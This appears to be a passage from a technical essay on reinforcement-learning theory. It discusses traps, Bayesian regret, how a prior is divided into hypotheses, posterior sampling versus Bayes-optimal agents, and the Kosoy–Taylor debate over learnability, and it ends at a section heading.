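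Requiring success with probability 1 may make the problem harder still. Suilen (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether one policy achieves a long-run goal with probability 1 in each of several decision processes. Most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Learnability only requires regret to vanish in the limit, so this result doesn't directly apply to it.

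When a hypothesis class is not learnable, one might look for its largest learnable part. This is especially important with the safety envelope, because a single hypothesis can rule out an action, however improbable that hypothesis is. Kosoy asked whether one can find the set of hypotheses with the most prior probability for which the procedure succeeds. She speculated that finding the best set is infeasible but that a fast algorithm can come within some fixed ratio of it, and that the Unique Games Conjecture might imply that no fast algorithm can achieve a better ratio.

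Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a proof of that conjecture in October 2026, with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard approximation method. However, nobody appears to have established Kosoy's link to the safety envelope.

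If every clause in the corridor has only two parts, a well-known fast algorithm decides whether all of them can be true together, so it is easy to test whether the whole class is learnable. Finding the learnable subset with the most prior probability means maximizing the total weight of the satisfied clauses, a problem known as MAX-2-SAT. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who notes that OpenAI also proved optimal hardness results for all constraint satisfaction problems, including MAX-2-SAT. So for these corridors Kosoy's guess about approximation is right. Her own question remains open, since the safety envelope can fail on learnable classes.

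### Whether the assumption says anything

People seem to learn about many dangers before they meet them. This suggests the assumption that the world contains traps, but that we know enough to avoid each one by the time we reach it. Kosoy found this assumption alluring, but she also raised the main objection to it. The assumption concerns the prior as a whole rather than any particular environment, and it is unclear whether it adds anything to the assumption that the prior is learnable.

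Kosoy's suggestion to consider only environments where some base policy avoids traps has the same weakness. For any learnable class, the learning algorithm itself can serve as the base policy, so the restriction excludes nothing from the class. She thought the restriction might have more content if the base policy also had to be computationally simple.

Kosoy suggested several other solutions. One was that humanity lives in a favourable environment, where a single person or small group can hardly lead everyone into a trap, so each human life resembles one episode of a long learning process. Taylor pointed to chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer. Dealing with them took scientific and political knowledge that nobody could have acquired alone in a lifetime. Kosoy answered that people can inherit knowledge from earlier generations, and that as far as she knew governments had acted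 only after some damage was visible. The second point somewhat limits the hypothesis, because it does not apply to a danger that people must handle correctly the first time.

Another attempt was a sequence of learners, each more powerful than the last: evolution, then humanity, then individuals or small groups. Each would rarely fall into traps, given what the earlier learners had discovered. This is more specific than "the prior is learnable" because it gives the order in which knowledge is acquired. Taylor doubted that it describes the actual world. Most species have gone extinct, and nobody can fully explore the present level, since that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence.

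Kosoy also proposed an "optimistic" prior, which gives less weight to hypotheses in which the agent's own policy would have high regret. The policy and the prior depend on each other, so one has to look for a consistent pair. In a simplified version on the panel, X and Y start at even odds, and a regret of 1 divides a hypothesis's weight by 100. If the agent plans to press A, Y loses weight, X rises to 99%, and pressing A is indeed the best plan. Planning to press B is equally consistent, with Y at 99%. Either way, the agent becomes almost certain which button is good without having observed anything. Taylor called the proposal a hack and compared it to assuming that things magically end up lower than expected, instead of having a theory of gravity.

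She wanted assumptions about how the world in fact works, and one of Kosoy's later suggestions is closer to that. An analytic function, such as a polynomial, sine or exponential, is determined everywhere by its values on any small interval. By contrast, a computer program with an "if" clause can behave one way in every case tried so far and differently in the next. If the laws that matter to an agent are analytic, it could in principle study a safe region and work out what happens in the dangerous ones. This assumption does not mention learnability, and physicists could have evidence for or against it, so it avoids the charge of circularity. Kosoy thought it relatively easy to formalise, but noted that finding the best policy in such environments is infeasible in general.

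## The view that both depend on how the prior is divided into hypotheses

Kosoy objected to assuming a learnable prior because the assumption concerns the prior as a whole and not any particular environment. She also argued that even the whole prior, treated as a single mixture environment, does not determine whether there is a trap. One also has to specify which hypotheses it consists of.

### A coin inside the panel

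Suppose an agent gives X and Y even odds. We could replace these two hypotheses with a single environment, C, in which a fair coin inside the panel lands before the agent can act. Heads connects A to Heaven and B to Hell, and tails does the reverse. The agent never sees the coin.

An agent that is certain of C makes the same predictions after every possible history as one that gives even odds to X and Y, because C is the mixture environment ζ* of the even-odds prior. Both expect A to lead to Heaven with probability ½, and after pressing A and receiving a reward of 1, both expect a reward of 1 forever. The same policies are therefore best for both agents.

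Regret, however, differs between the two classes. X and Y each have value 1, but C has value ½, because somebody who knew everything about C would know that there is a coin but not how it landed. "Press A" therefore has a Bayesian regret of ½ on the class {X, Y} and a regret of 0 in C. Neither button is a trap in C, since both are worth ½. Letting the minute run out is still a trap, but the best policy for C avoids it. The class {C} is learnable, like every class with one member.

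Hell is no easier to leave in C than in X or Y, and the agent has the same even chance of ending up there. The coin makes no difference to whether Hell is a trap if a trap is a set of states that one cannot leave, as Taylor first understood the word. It matters only for traps in Kosoy's sense, because her definition compares an action with the best action available to someone who knows the environment, and how the prior is divided into hypotheses determines what that person knows.

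Kosoy's own explanation was that the division separates subjective uncertainty, which comes from the agent's limited knowledge, from objective uncertainty, which comes from unpredictability in the world. With X and Y there is a fact the agent does not know, while with C there is only chance. Regret includes losses that come from the agent's ignorance, but not losses that come from bad luck.

The argument works only if the two descriptions agree about everything the agent could observe. If the agent could unscrew the panel and look for a coin, an agent certain of C would expect to find one, and the two mixtures would differ. They would also differ if there were ten panels, all wired alike within X and within Y but each with its own coin in C. An agent with hypotheses X and Y would then learn from the first press which button to press on the other nine panels, whereas an agent certain of C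 would learn nothing about them.

Someone who thinks that irreversibility belongs to the environment can accept all of this, because X, Y and C are environments, and the rule of each determines which of its actions are traps. But the agent's probabilities for what it will see do not determine whether its hypotheses contain X and Y or only C. The view that learnability belongs to the hypothesis class has the same gap. It is correct once the class is specified, but more than one class is compatible with the same predictions.

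### The regret of a division

Kosoy later turned the remark into a formula. It starts from a set H of hypotheses, a prior ζ over them, and a map ρ that assigns an environment ρ(h) to each hypothesis h. With the map, a hypothesis can be a partial statement such as "the left lever pays", and ρ(h) can still contain chance. The mixture environment is

ζ* = E[ρ(h)],  with h drawn from ζ

The environment is drawn once, before the first step, and does not change afterward. Suppose one of two levers always gives a reward and the agent does not know which. In the mixture, a lever that has given a reward once will always give one. If the two hypotheses were instead averaged again at every step, each lever would give a reward half the time and there would be nothing to learn.

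The lowest Bayesian regret that any policy can achieve is then

Rg(γ) = E[V(ρ(h), γ)] − V(ζ*, γ)

The first term is the expected utility of an agent that is told which hypothesis is true before it starts. The second is the highest expected utility an agent can get without being told. Rg is the difference, so an agent should give up at most Rg in expected utility to learn which hypothesis is true. Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of perfect information. With X and Y, Rg is 1 − ½ = ½, and with C it is ½ − ½ = 0.

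Every division of the same mixture has the same V(ζ*), so only the first term depends on the division. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this to policies that are not Bayes-optimal. It shows that any policy's Bayesian regret equals the least achievable regret plus the policy's shortfall from the Bayes-optimal one. An agent that lets the minute run out has a shortfall of ½, so its regret is ½ + ½ = 1 with X and Y, and 0 + ½ = ½ with C. Changing the division changes every policy's regret by the same amount.

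In the framework of *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, the agent's benchmark can also be an oracle that knows only part of the environment. One can think of a division as a choice of oracle. The oracle for {X, Y} knows which button is good, and the oracle for {C} knows only that there is a coin.

There are divisions between these two extremes. Suppose one hypothesis is a panel on which A is good with probability 0.9, and the other is a panel on which B is good with probability 0.9, at even odds. Their mixture is again ζ*. An agent that knows which hypothesis is true can choose correctly with probability 0.9, while one that doesn't can do so with probability 0.5, so the least regret is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If 0.6 replaces 0.9 in both hypotheses, the least regret is 0.1.

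### Why merging hypotheses never raises regret

Under a fixed policy π, the agent's expected utility in the mixture is the weighted average of its expected utilities under the hypotheses:

E[U | π, ζ*] = Σ ζ(h) E[U | π, ρ(h)]

Expected utility is therefore a linear function of the environment. The value V is the maximum of these linear functions, one for each policy, and a maximum of linear functions is always convex. In the same 2002 paper that proved the results on self-optimizing policies, Hutter stated both properties as a theorem. Convexity means that

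V(ζ*, γ) ≤ Σ ζ(h) V(ρ(h), γ)

Under each hypothesis, the best policy for the mixture earns at most as much as the best policy for that hypothesis. Hutter sums this up loosely as "a mixture can never increase performance". Rg is therefore never negative.

For the panel, let w be the probability of X. "Press A" is worth w and "press B" is worth 1 − w, so the value of the mixture is the larger of the two. Plotted against w, this value forms a V that falls from 1 at w = 0 to ½ at w = ½ and rises back to 1 at w = 1. The straight line between its ends stays at a height of 1. Rg is the vertical gap between the line and the curve, which is the smaller of w and 1 − w.

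Now sort the hypotheses into groups and replace each group G with the mixture of its members, giving it their total weight ζ(G). Convexity applies inside each group as well, so the value of the new hypothesis is at most the average value of the old ones. The first term of Rg can only fall, and V(ζ*) does not change. The exact relation is

Rg(before merging) = Rg(after merging) + Σ ζ(G) Rg(within G),  summed over all groups G

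where Rg(within G) is the least regret of an agent that knows the true hypothesis belongs to G but not which member it is. Merging removes this second part from the account. When X and Y merge into C there is one group, and the equation reads ½ = 0 + ½.

Researchers use similar splits to analyse practical algorithms. *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an agent that is uncertain about the structure of its environment and, given the structure, about the exact transition probabilities and rewards. The paper splits the agent's Bayesian regret into the regret from having to identify the structure and the regret that would remain if the agent knew it, and bounds each part separately. The agent acts in repeated episodes, so it gets many fresh starts. Without them, one part of the regret can vanish as the horizon grows while the other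 does not.

### When the regret vanishes

Suppose the least regret at some discount factor is 0.0001. Under the Bayes-optimal policy, hypotheses with regret above 0.01 then have a total weight of at most 1%, since otherwise the average regret would exceed 0.0001. In general, if Rg is δ, the hypotheses with regret above √δ have a total weight of at most √δ. Conversely, a policy with regret of at most ε on all but a fraction ε of the weight has a Bayesian regret of at most 2ε. So Rg goes to zero exactly when a single family of policies becomes nearly optimal for almost all of the prior's weight.

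*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that this is equivalent to learnability for a countable class in which every hypothesis has positive weight. The endless row of buttons shows why "almost all" is enough. The one environment in which the agent goes to Hell changes with the horizon, and the weight of its hypothesis goes to zero.

In Kosoy's geometric description of the condition, the hypotheses of a learnable division all lie in a convex set around ζ* on which V becomes affine as γ approaches 1. This means that, in the limit, the value of V at any mixture of environments in the set is the weighted average of its values at those environments. Kosoy thinks there are typically many learnable divisions.

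In the panel example, suppose the agent is 75% sure of X. This prior can be divided into two equally weighted hypotheses, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for X. Both lie on the straight part of the value graph between w = ½ and w = 1, where pressing A is best, so the least regret is ½·0.9 + ½·0.6 − 0.75 = 0. With X and Y as the hypotheses, it is 0.25. At even odds, the mixture is at the corner of the graph. Any two different hypotheses that are mixtures of X and Y and average out to even odds must lie on opposite sides of the corner, so the least regret is positive.

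Now let the agent know that it is in Heaven, where one of two levers pays 1 at every step, and let w be the probability that it is the left one. The agent pulls the likelier lever and switches if it gets nothing. This gives

V = 1 − (1−γ) min(w, 1−w)

The graph still has a corner at w = ½, but the corner's depth is only ½(1−γ), so the graph flattens as the horizon grows. At γ = 0.99 its lowest value is 0.995.

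Convexity also explains why the exact prior probabilities do not matter for learnability. A convex curve that touches the straight line joining its ends anywhere in between must follow that line all the way. So if the gap vanishes in the limit at one pair of positive weights, it vanishes at every such pair.

### A button and two levers

Combining the button with the levers gives a prior that contains both kinds of uncertainty. In round 0 the agent presses button A or B, one of which leads to Heaven and the other to Hell, and gets no reward. In every later round it pulls the left or right lever. In Heaven one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, while in Hell both always give 0. The agent considers each button equally likely to lead to Heaven and, independently, each lever equally likely to be the one that gives 1 there, so each of the four combinations has probability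 ¼.

An agent that knew both facts would earn 1 in every round from round 1 onwards, which is worth γ, or 0.99 at γ = 0.99. An agent that knows neither can do no better than press a button, pull a lever, and switch levers if the first one does not pay. It reaches Heaven half the time. Once there, it has an even chance of missing the reward in round 1, which is worth (1−γ)γ. So

V(ζ*) = ½ [γ − ½(1−γ)γ] = ½ (0.99 − 0.00495) = 0.492525

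This is the second term of Rg for every division. The first term depends on what the hypotheses specify.

With all four combinations as separate hypotheses, the first term is 0.99 and the least regret is 0.99 − 0.492525 = 0.497475.

If the hypotheses specify only which button is good, each still leaves the lever at even odds. An agent that knows the good button always reaches Heaven but may miss the first reward, so the first term is 0.99 − 0.00495 = 0.98505. The minimum regret is 0.98505 − 0.492525 = 0.492525.

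If the hypotheses specify only the good lever, the agent still has to guess the button. It reaches Heaven half the time, and in those cases it misses no reward after round 0. The first term of the regret is therefore ½·0.99 = 0.495, and the least regret is 0.495 − 0.492525 = 0.002475.

| What the hypotheses specify | Number of hypotheses | Least regret at γ = 0.99 | Least regret at γ = 0.999 | Limit as γ → 1 |
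|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button and lever | 4 | 0.4975 | 0.4997 | ½ |
| Button only | 2 | 0.4925 | 0.4993 | ½ |
| Lever only | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent, its policy and its prospects are the same in all four rows, but the prior is unlearnable under the first two divisions and learnable under the last two.

The merging formula gives the same totals. When the four hypotheses merge into two that specify only the lever, the regret of 0.497475 splits into the 0.002475 in the table and 0.495, the gain from also knowing the button for an agent that already knows the lever. When they merge into two that specify only the button, it splits into 0.492525 and 0.00495. Knowing the lever is thus worth twice as much to an agent that knows the button (0.00495) as to one that has to guess it (0.002475), because the guessing agent ends up in Hell half the time, where levers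 make no difference.

### Learnable information

Kosoy interprets such cases as showing that a prior can contain both information that an agent can learn and information that it cannot. A division whose regret vanishes represents some of the learnable information. In the example, the agent can learn which lever pays but not which button is good.

This fits the account of learning in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, where an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. The agent that pulls a lever and switches after a failure soon behaves as if it had been told which lever to pull. With the buttons, no agent can reliably behave as if it had been told the good one, because it has to press one before it has any evidence.

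"Learnable" in this sense differs from "possible to find out". After pressing a button and trying both levers, the agent knows which button was good, but by then the knowledge is useless. An agent in Hell never finds out which lever gives reward in Heaven, but the lever still counts as learnable because knowing it would not help the agent do any better in Hell.

The learnable information in a prior cannot always be collected into a single most detailed division, as the example shows. Suppose that button A and the left lever are on the left side of the room, and button B and the right lever are on the right. The prior can then be divided into two hypotheses, one in which the good lever is on the same side as the good button and one in which it is on the opposite side. Each hypothesis contains two of the four combinations.

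An agent that knows whether the two sides match still has to guess the button. If it guesses correctly, it also knows which lever to pull. Its expected utility is therefore ½·0.99 = 0.495, and the least regret is 0.002475, the same as when the hypotheses specify only the lever. So whether the sides match is learnable too. But an agent that knew both this and the good lever could work out the good button, so the regret for any division that specifies both facts tends to ½. "What the agent can learn" therefore does not define a unique list of facts, even for a single prior. Similarly, there is no largest learnable hypothesis class.

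### Whether "learnable" still means anything

All the hypotheses in a prior can always be merged into one. The first term of Rg is then V(ζ*), the same as the second, so the regret is zero at every discount factor. This works for X and Y, for a minefield without a map, and for AIXI's prior over all computable environments. If every prior is learnable under some division, then calling a prior learnable without naming the division gives no information about it. An engineer could also eliminate any regret by changing the list of hypotheses, without making the agent any less dangerous.

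Kosoy's formula was meant to provide a notion of sample complexity, the amount of experience an agent needs in order to learn something, that would still make sense when there are traps. She also wanted it to be non-trivial for an agent with unlimited computing power, which ruled out measuring how hard the best policy is to compute. For this purpose, the useful question is which information a prior lets an agent learn, and how fast. Merging all the hypotheses into one is the trivial case, with no information to learn. A prior can be called learnable only with respect to a particular division, but such statements still have content. In the example, it is a mathematical fact that the regret for the lever goes to zero and the regret for the button does not.

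Low regret can still be misleading, because it can mean that the information is worthless. Suppose the hypotheses specify the colour of a wall that the agent will never see and that affects nothing. The regret is zero, although the agent learns nothing about the wall. One way to distinguish this case from learning is to compare the agent with a blindfolded one. In the button-and-lever example, a blindfolded agent never sees whether a lever has given a reward, so each pull has a ¼ chance of producing one, and its expected utility is ¼·0.99 = 0.2475. The sighted agent gets 0.4925, so nearly half of its utility comes from finding the right lever. In the wall example, a blindfold would not change the agent's utility.

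The question of speed also has a definite answer, since the least regret for the lever is ¼γ(1−γ), which falls below 0.001 once the horizon is about 250 steps.

A lock with a 20-digit binary password takes far longer. The agent enters one digit per step, has to start over after a wrong attempt, and receives a reward of 1 at every step once the lock is open. The agent can always try again, so there is no trap, and the prior over all 1,048,576 passwords is learnable. But trying them all takes about 21 million steps. The lowest achievable regret is about 0.95 with a horizon of a million steps, 0.01 with a billion, and 0.001 with about ten billion.

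*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses a password game of this kind to show that excluding traps is not enough for good regret bounds. For bandits, it cites a result by Russo and Van Roy in which regret grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, a measure of how much there is to learn. The lock shows that general environments have no similar bound in terms of the length of the environment's shortest description, its diameter and the horizon. Its description needs only 20 digits on top of the general rules, and an agent that knew the password could get from any state to the open lock in fewer than 40 steps. But the time needed to find the password doubles with every extra digit.

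The problem arises because the agent is compared with one that already knows the password. Priors that favour short programs contain many such families of hypotheses, each consisting of one short program combined with every possible string of digits. Kosoy has proposed grouping the hypotheses by the program they share. The agent is then compared with one that knows how the lock works but not its password, and can feasibly compete with it.

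## The view that only the mixture matters

Grouping the passwords by program gives the agent an easier standard to meet, but does not help it open the lock sooner. An agent that maximises expected utility under its prior can ignore the grouping.

Taylor recommended an agent of this kind in 2018. It would keep both X and Y, give up on regret bounds and maximise expected utility. She thought that regret bounds suited bounded optimisation problems but not decisions that steer a civilisation, and that leaving learning theory behind would be good. Her model was something like AIXI, with a fixed prior, so most of the difficulty lies in choosing that prior. Taylor expected this to be hard, and thought learning theory might at least suggest which priors to use.

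She did not discuss how to divide the prior, but on her view the division hardly matters, because the Bayes-optimal policy depends only on the mixture ζ*. If only expected utility counts, dividing ζ* into X and Y does not change what the agent should do, and neither does the finding that {X, Y} is unlearnable.

### One known problem with a hidden state

An agent that does not know which environment it is in can treat its situation as a single environment with known rules and one hidden fact. Brunskill (2012), in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains*, does this for any finite set of possible decision processes by making the identity of the true process a part of the state that never changes and that the agent cannot see. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process.

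The translation also works in reverse. *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues, 2016) shows that if a decision process's hidden variables are constant or change only deterministically, the process is equivalent to a set of fully observable processes, one for each value of a hidden parameter. So the two panels X and Y, and the single panel C with a coin inside, are the same planning problem written in two ways.

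To solve it, the agent adds its own beliefs to the state. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, describe the resulting **Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process**. Each of its states is a pair (s, b), where s is the physical state and b is the list of probabilities the agent gives to its hypotheses. An action a changes both:

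P(s′, b′ | s, b, a) = Σ b(μ) μ(s′ | s, a),  summed over all μ in H

Here b′ is b updated by Bayes' rule on the move from s to s′. The agent knows every term in this formula, so it can in principle work out the Bayes-optimal policy before it acts. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because the formula already includes the value of information for the agent's later choices.

On the panel, b is determined by one number, the probability w that A is the good button. In the version with no time limit, a gauge points to the good button with probability 0.6, so each reading multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. At γ = 0.999 and even starting odds, the best plan is to wait until one button leads by 11 readings and then press it. This plan takes about 54 steps on average, leaves the agent 98.9% sure, and has a value of 0.937. Waiting for a fixed 346 readings, the number based on the earlier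 argument about error rates for this horizon, has a value of only about 0.71.

Brunskill tried this kind of planning in a world with traps. An agent on a grid has to kill a monster called the wumpus without being killed or falling into a pit, and it does not know which of 3,840 possible layouts it is in. A policy within 0.001 of Bayes-optimal scored 0.656 on average, against 0.478 for a learning algorithm that adds a bonus for trying actions with uncertain effects. The bonus ignores the harm that exploration might do. Algorithms of that family usually aim to be nearly optimal on all but a finite number of steps, but one of those exceptions could be a step into a pit.

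### A third button

The division has made no difference so far, but it does after a small change to the panel. Suppose there is a third button that pays 0.9 at every step forever, and the agent still gives even odds to X and Y. A and B each have an expected value of 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent presses the third button however we divide the prior.

Posterior sampling behaves differently because it plans for one hypothesis at a time. If it draws X, it presses A, and if it draws Y, it presses B. It never presses the third button, which is second best under both hypotheses, and its expected utility is 0.5. If X and Y are merged into a single hypothesis, the best policy for that hypothesis is to press the third button, so posterior sampling presses it and its expected utility rises to 0.9.

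One can also use two hypotheses that each favour a different button without being certain of it:

| Hypotheses, at even odds | Best button under each | Posterior sampling earns | Bayes-optimal policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is good for certain; B is good for certain | A; B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A is good with probability 0.95; B is good with probability 0.95 | A; B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A is good with probability 0.6; B is good with probability 0.6 | Third; third | 0.9 | 0.9 |
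| One merged hypothesis | Third | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The mixture is the same in every row, so the division makes a difference of 0.4 to what this agent can expect to earn.

Someone who thinks only the mixture matters can reply that posterior sampling is a bad algorithm for this problem. That seems right, though incomplete. Posterior sampling loses nothing on the two levers in Heaven if it redraws after every step, because one failed pull shows which lever gives the reward. It goes wrong on the buttons because it acts as if it already knew something it can learn only by taking the risk. And when all the hypotheses are merged, the best policy for the hypothesis drawn is the Bayes-optimal policy, so the agent has to solve the problem that sampling was supposed to avoid.

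Taylor made a similar complaint about posterior sampling, which Kosoy had offered as proof that learning algorithms need not work by pure trial and error, since an agent does not have to try what its beliefs already rule out. Suppose the agent gives a 5% chance to a hypothesis on which nuclear war is good, say because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. The agent would then start a war with 5% probability in each learning period. If peacetime brings no evidence either way, the chance that it has started a war passes one half after 14 periods.

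A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs weighs the two cases by their probability. Suppose peace is worth 0.5, and war is worth 0.8 if the strange hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise. War then has an expected utility of 0.05 · 0.8 = 0.04, so the agent keeps the peace.

Kosoy answered that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, or at least penalise it heavily. The agent's initial policy favours peace because the pro-peace hypothesis is more likely, so that policy loses value much faster if the pro-war hypothesis is true. Her "optimistic" prior rests on this reasoning. The reasoning gives the right result here only because the agent's initial leaning was correct.

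Taylor objected to the idea that algorithms built for forgiving environments would be safe to run in this one, but not to the research itself. She expected a roughly Bayesian agent to have a good chance of avoiding very bad outcomes, and doubted that any asymptotically optimal agent could be both useful and reasonably safe. The later theorem by Cohen and colleagues supports her doubt about asymptotically optimal agents, but it does not cover agents that meet Kosoy's standard.

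### The cost of computing the best policy

Kosoy's most concrete reply to Taylor was that an agent may have nothing better than posterior sampling. Exact Bayes-optimality is intractable even for a few small decision processes. Posterior sampling is a good substitute when there are no traps, because its expected utility approaches the optimum as the horizon grows, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem if the prior is an explicit list of decision processes. But if there are traps, an agent using it is more or less certain to enter one given enough time.

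In 2018 Kosoy did not know whether some other fast algorithm could take its place. She asked theoretical computer scientists online and later reported an answer. The problem is NP-hard even if every hypothesis is deterministic, and unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always come within c/N of the best expected utility, where N is the number of hypotheses and c is some constant.

The corridor of rooms and clauses gives such a bound. With N equally weighted clauses, the agent's expected utility at long horizons is the share of clauses that its choices satisfy. An algorithm with an error below 1/N could therefore tell whether any choices satisfy every clause.

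This bound is weak when there are many hypotheses. With a million of them, it rules out only an accuracy of about one in a million. The corridor also supports a stronger bound. If every clause involves three different variables, an agent that tosses a coin in each room satisfies ⅞ of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that even when some choices satisfy every clause, it is NP-hard to find choices that satisfy any fixed share above ⅞. A fast algorithm must therefore sometimes lose almost an eighth of the attainable utility, however many hypotheses there are. In these cases the class is learnable, but the agent has no feasible way to find the policy that learns it.

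One could still ask for a weaker guarantee that refers only to the mixture. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests fixing some baseline policy π₀ and measuring how much of the possible improvement over it a policy π achieves:

(E[U | π] − E[U | π₀]) / (E[U | π*] − E[U | π₀])

Here π* is the Bayes-optimal policy and all expectations are under the prior. With three buttons and a baseline of pressing A, the third button scores 1 and posterior sampling over X and Y scores 0. In the corridor, it is easy to find a baseline that satisfies ⅞ of the clauses, and Håstad's theorem then implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed positive score for every prior and baseline.

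These are worst cases, and many practical problems are easier. Brunskill computed a nearly Bayes-optimal policy for all 3,840 layouts of the wumpus world, and Chen and colleagues report good results on robot-planning problems with up to 10²⁰ states. Arumugam and Singh offer one explanation, based on a policy's information horizon, which they define as the number of steps after which the policy is sure to have identified the environment. After that, the agent only has to follow the best policy for a known environment. On the panel, one press identifies the environment, so planning is trivial even though {X, Y} is unlearnable. Kosoy's own programme has the same difficulty, because checking whether a prior is learnable is also NP-hard.

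Still, the result changes what the view can claim, because in general no feasible agent can maximise expected utility exactly. The ideal choice doesn't depend on how the mixture is divided into hypotheses, but real agents have to approximate it. If they do so by planning for one hypothesis at a time, the choice of hypotheses affects what they do.

### Success on average and success in this world

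Kosoy also thought that Bayes-optimality doesn't fully explain why intelligent animals outcompete animals that rely on instinct, or how evolution produced general intelligence in a rather restricted environment. Both are easier to understand if intelligence works in all or most environments than if it works only on average over a very broad collection of them. On the panel, the Bayes-optimal agent expects ½, but in any actual panel it gets 1 or 0, and Bayes-optimality doesn't determine which. Kosoy added that people who worry about a hostile AI worry that it would succeed in this universe, not in some average of universes.

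Taylor's answer was that evolution selects the prior. There are many simple priors, evolution tries a lot of them, and the animals alive today have inherited ones that do well in our world. Such an animal could run something like AIXI and succeed because of its prior, with no guarantee that it would succeed in other worlds.

Kosoy accepted that this removes the coincidence from the animal's side, but thought it left unexplained why any simple prior does well in this universe. An agent with unlimited computing power could be born knowing physics, if physics is simple enough, but she knew of no similar argument for agents with limited computing power. She expected evolution to find a prior that is simple, gives the true environment a high probability and is approximately learnable. If the prior is not approximately learnable, giving the true environment a high probability does not guarantee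 good performance. Learnability is therefore still a condition on a good prior, so the question of how to divide that prior remains.

Kosoy has since sketched a theorem that connects selection with learning. If a finite program acts optimally, as γ approaches 1, in an environment too complex for any finite program to describe, then it must also be optimal in other environments. Otherwise, "the environment in which this program is optimal" would be a finite description of that environment. So there must be infinitely many environments in which the program is optimal, and it is a learning algorithm for all of them. Selection for success in one sufficiently complex environment would then produce agents that succeed in many.

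The sketch is meant for environments without traps, and the class it yields may not be interesting. For example, an agent that always presses button A is optimal in infinitely many environments that differ only in what button B does, but it has not learned much.

### Bayesian paranoia

Kosoy still objected that Bayesian agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds. If an agent finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to Hell, it will never lift the arm, and so never find out that this is false. She calls this "Bayesian paranoia".

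Suppose the agent earns 0.9 at every step with its arm down. Lifting the arm would raise this to 1 forever, unless the bad hypothesis is true, in which case it leads to Hell. The agent lifts its arm only if the probability of the bad hypothesis is below 10%. At 11% it keeps the arm down, observes nothing that would change its belief, and still assigns the bad hypothesis a probability of 11% after a million steps. If lifting the arm is in fact harmless, the agent is Bayes-optimal throughout but has a regret of 0.1 at every γ, so a longer horizon does not help.

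This is the same caution that made the Bayes-optimal agent look sensible in the three-button example. Posterior sampling would, with probability 0.89, lift the arm on its first draw and collect the extra reward, for the same reason that it presses A or B. Whether the cautious agent is prudent or paranoid depends on whether 11% was a reasonable probability, which expected utility maximisation takes as given.

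Kosoy points out, in a note on how to recognise goal-directed behaviour, that every policy is optimal for some prior, namely one on which any departure from the policy ends terribly. Calling an agent Bayes-optimal therefore excludes no behaviour unless one also says something about the prior. Calling a prior learnable without naming a division has much the same problem.

Kosoy suspected that some optimism is part of what people mean by rationality. The scientists who first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably did not know enough physics to be sure they would not destroy the world, and they had few other ways to learn. As far as she knew, nobody seriously worried about a physics experiment until the RHIC particle collider, unless one counts Edward Teller's suggestion that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In both cases people could name a specific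 danger because they already knew a good deal. The record of safe experiments is weaker evidence than it looks, because any civilisation able to consult its record would find that its experiments had not destroyed it.

Taylor's point about evolution helps with only some actions. Animals that never lifted a limb would have lost out to those that did, so selection removes that kind of paranoia. It can also produce justified fear, such as vertigo near cliff edges, an example from a reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. The species acquired that fear because some individuals fell. But selection needs a population in which some members make the mistake and others survive it. No such population exists for nuclear war, so evolution cannot have tuned anyone's prior about it.

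### Learning about one's own prior

Kosoy's later work tries to keep Bayes-optimality as the aim while making it feasible to approach. A **metacognitive agent** can act in the world and can also run programs and observe their output. Kosoy's motivation is that traps make it impossible in general to learn about the physical world, but an agent with ample computing power can learn about computations, provided that running them has no harmful side effects. The agent can also learn about its own prior in this way.

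In a simplified model, the agent has an unlearnable prior but can quickly compute the probability of each next observation after any history, so it can use the prior as a simulator. With the three buttons, it might simulate a thousand presses of A, using only computing time, and find that about half end in Hell. It then looks for a coarser description that fits these results, such as "the third button is safe, and A and B each have an even chance of ending in Hell". Kosoy calls such a description a metahypothesis. In her example, it consists of a simple rule that marks some actions as safe, together with a learnable set of environments in which safe actions lose no long-term value. If the environments are only partly specified, the agent plans for the worst case that fits the specification.

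The agent uses two algorithms. The first finds a metahypothesis that is true of the prior, and because it runs in simulation, it does not have to weigh exploration against reward. The second uses the metahypothesis to act in the real environment and learns whatever the metahypothesis leaves open in the ordinary way. In the simplest version, the agent finishes simulating before it acts. In a more realistic version, it does both at once and simulates from its current beliefs, so that it can exploit a useful metahypothesis whenever one starts to fit.

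The agent here aims at the Bayes-optimal policy for ζ*, as Taylor proposed in the 2018 exchange, but does so through hypotheses that it can learn, as Kosoy wanted. The agent searches for a division that makes its own planning problem manageable, so the designer no longer fixes one in advance. In related work, Arumugam and Singh group similar belief states to speed up planning, with some loss of accuracy.

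Kosoy has published this method only as a sketch, and its guarantee applies only when a useful metahypothesis exists. In the corridor of three-variable clauses, there may be none that the agent can find quickly. Errors in the prior also affect the method. An agent that gives an 11% chance to the bad hypothesis about its arm will see about 11% of its simulated arm-lifts end in Hell, so it will keep the arm down.

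## Deterministic worlds or chance: which division is the right one

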